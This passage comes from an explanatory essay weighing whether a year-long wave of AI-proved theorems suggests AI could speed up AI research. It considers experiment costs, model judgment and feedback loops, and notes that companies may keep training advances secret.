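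Those experiments cost money even when the idea is bad. If each quick test used $10,000 worth of chip time (an illustrative figure, and many useful experiments are cheaper), testing all 4,000 would cost $40 million, at least ten times the estimate for OpenAI's whole mathematics run. At the mathematics run's lower cost, OpenAI could afford a model that failed nine times out of ten. A model with good judgment could skip most of the bad ideas, but METR found that current models are weakest in judgment.

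AI research looks more prone to a runaway than mathematics on the third comparison, how much one result makes the next easier. A new theorem helps with the few problems it bears on but doesn't improve the model's ability to prove others. A better training method can improve the models used for further AI research, a feedback loop mostly missing from the mathematical wave. The gains from these methods don't simply add up, though, because the computing power saved by one may overlap with that saved by another, whereas a theorem stays true whatever anyone proves later.

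The wave therefore supports one half of Patel's claim better than the other. It shows that a model can go from occasional successes to hundreds in about a year once its reasoning is reliable enough, and nothing obvious prevents the same jump in the parts of AI research that a computer can check quickly. It has little bearing on whether progress would then keep accelerating, because proving the 372 theorems did not improve the model.

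Outsiders might also miss such a wave in AI research. Koucký and Rozhoň's *TCS500 benchmark* lists problems in theoretical computer science that were open on 1 January 2026, with the earliest public date they could find for each solution. A similar list of open questions about training AI models would be much harder to maintain, because a company that answers one has a strong reason to keep the answer secret.
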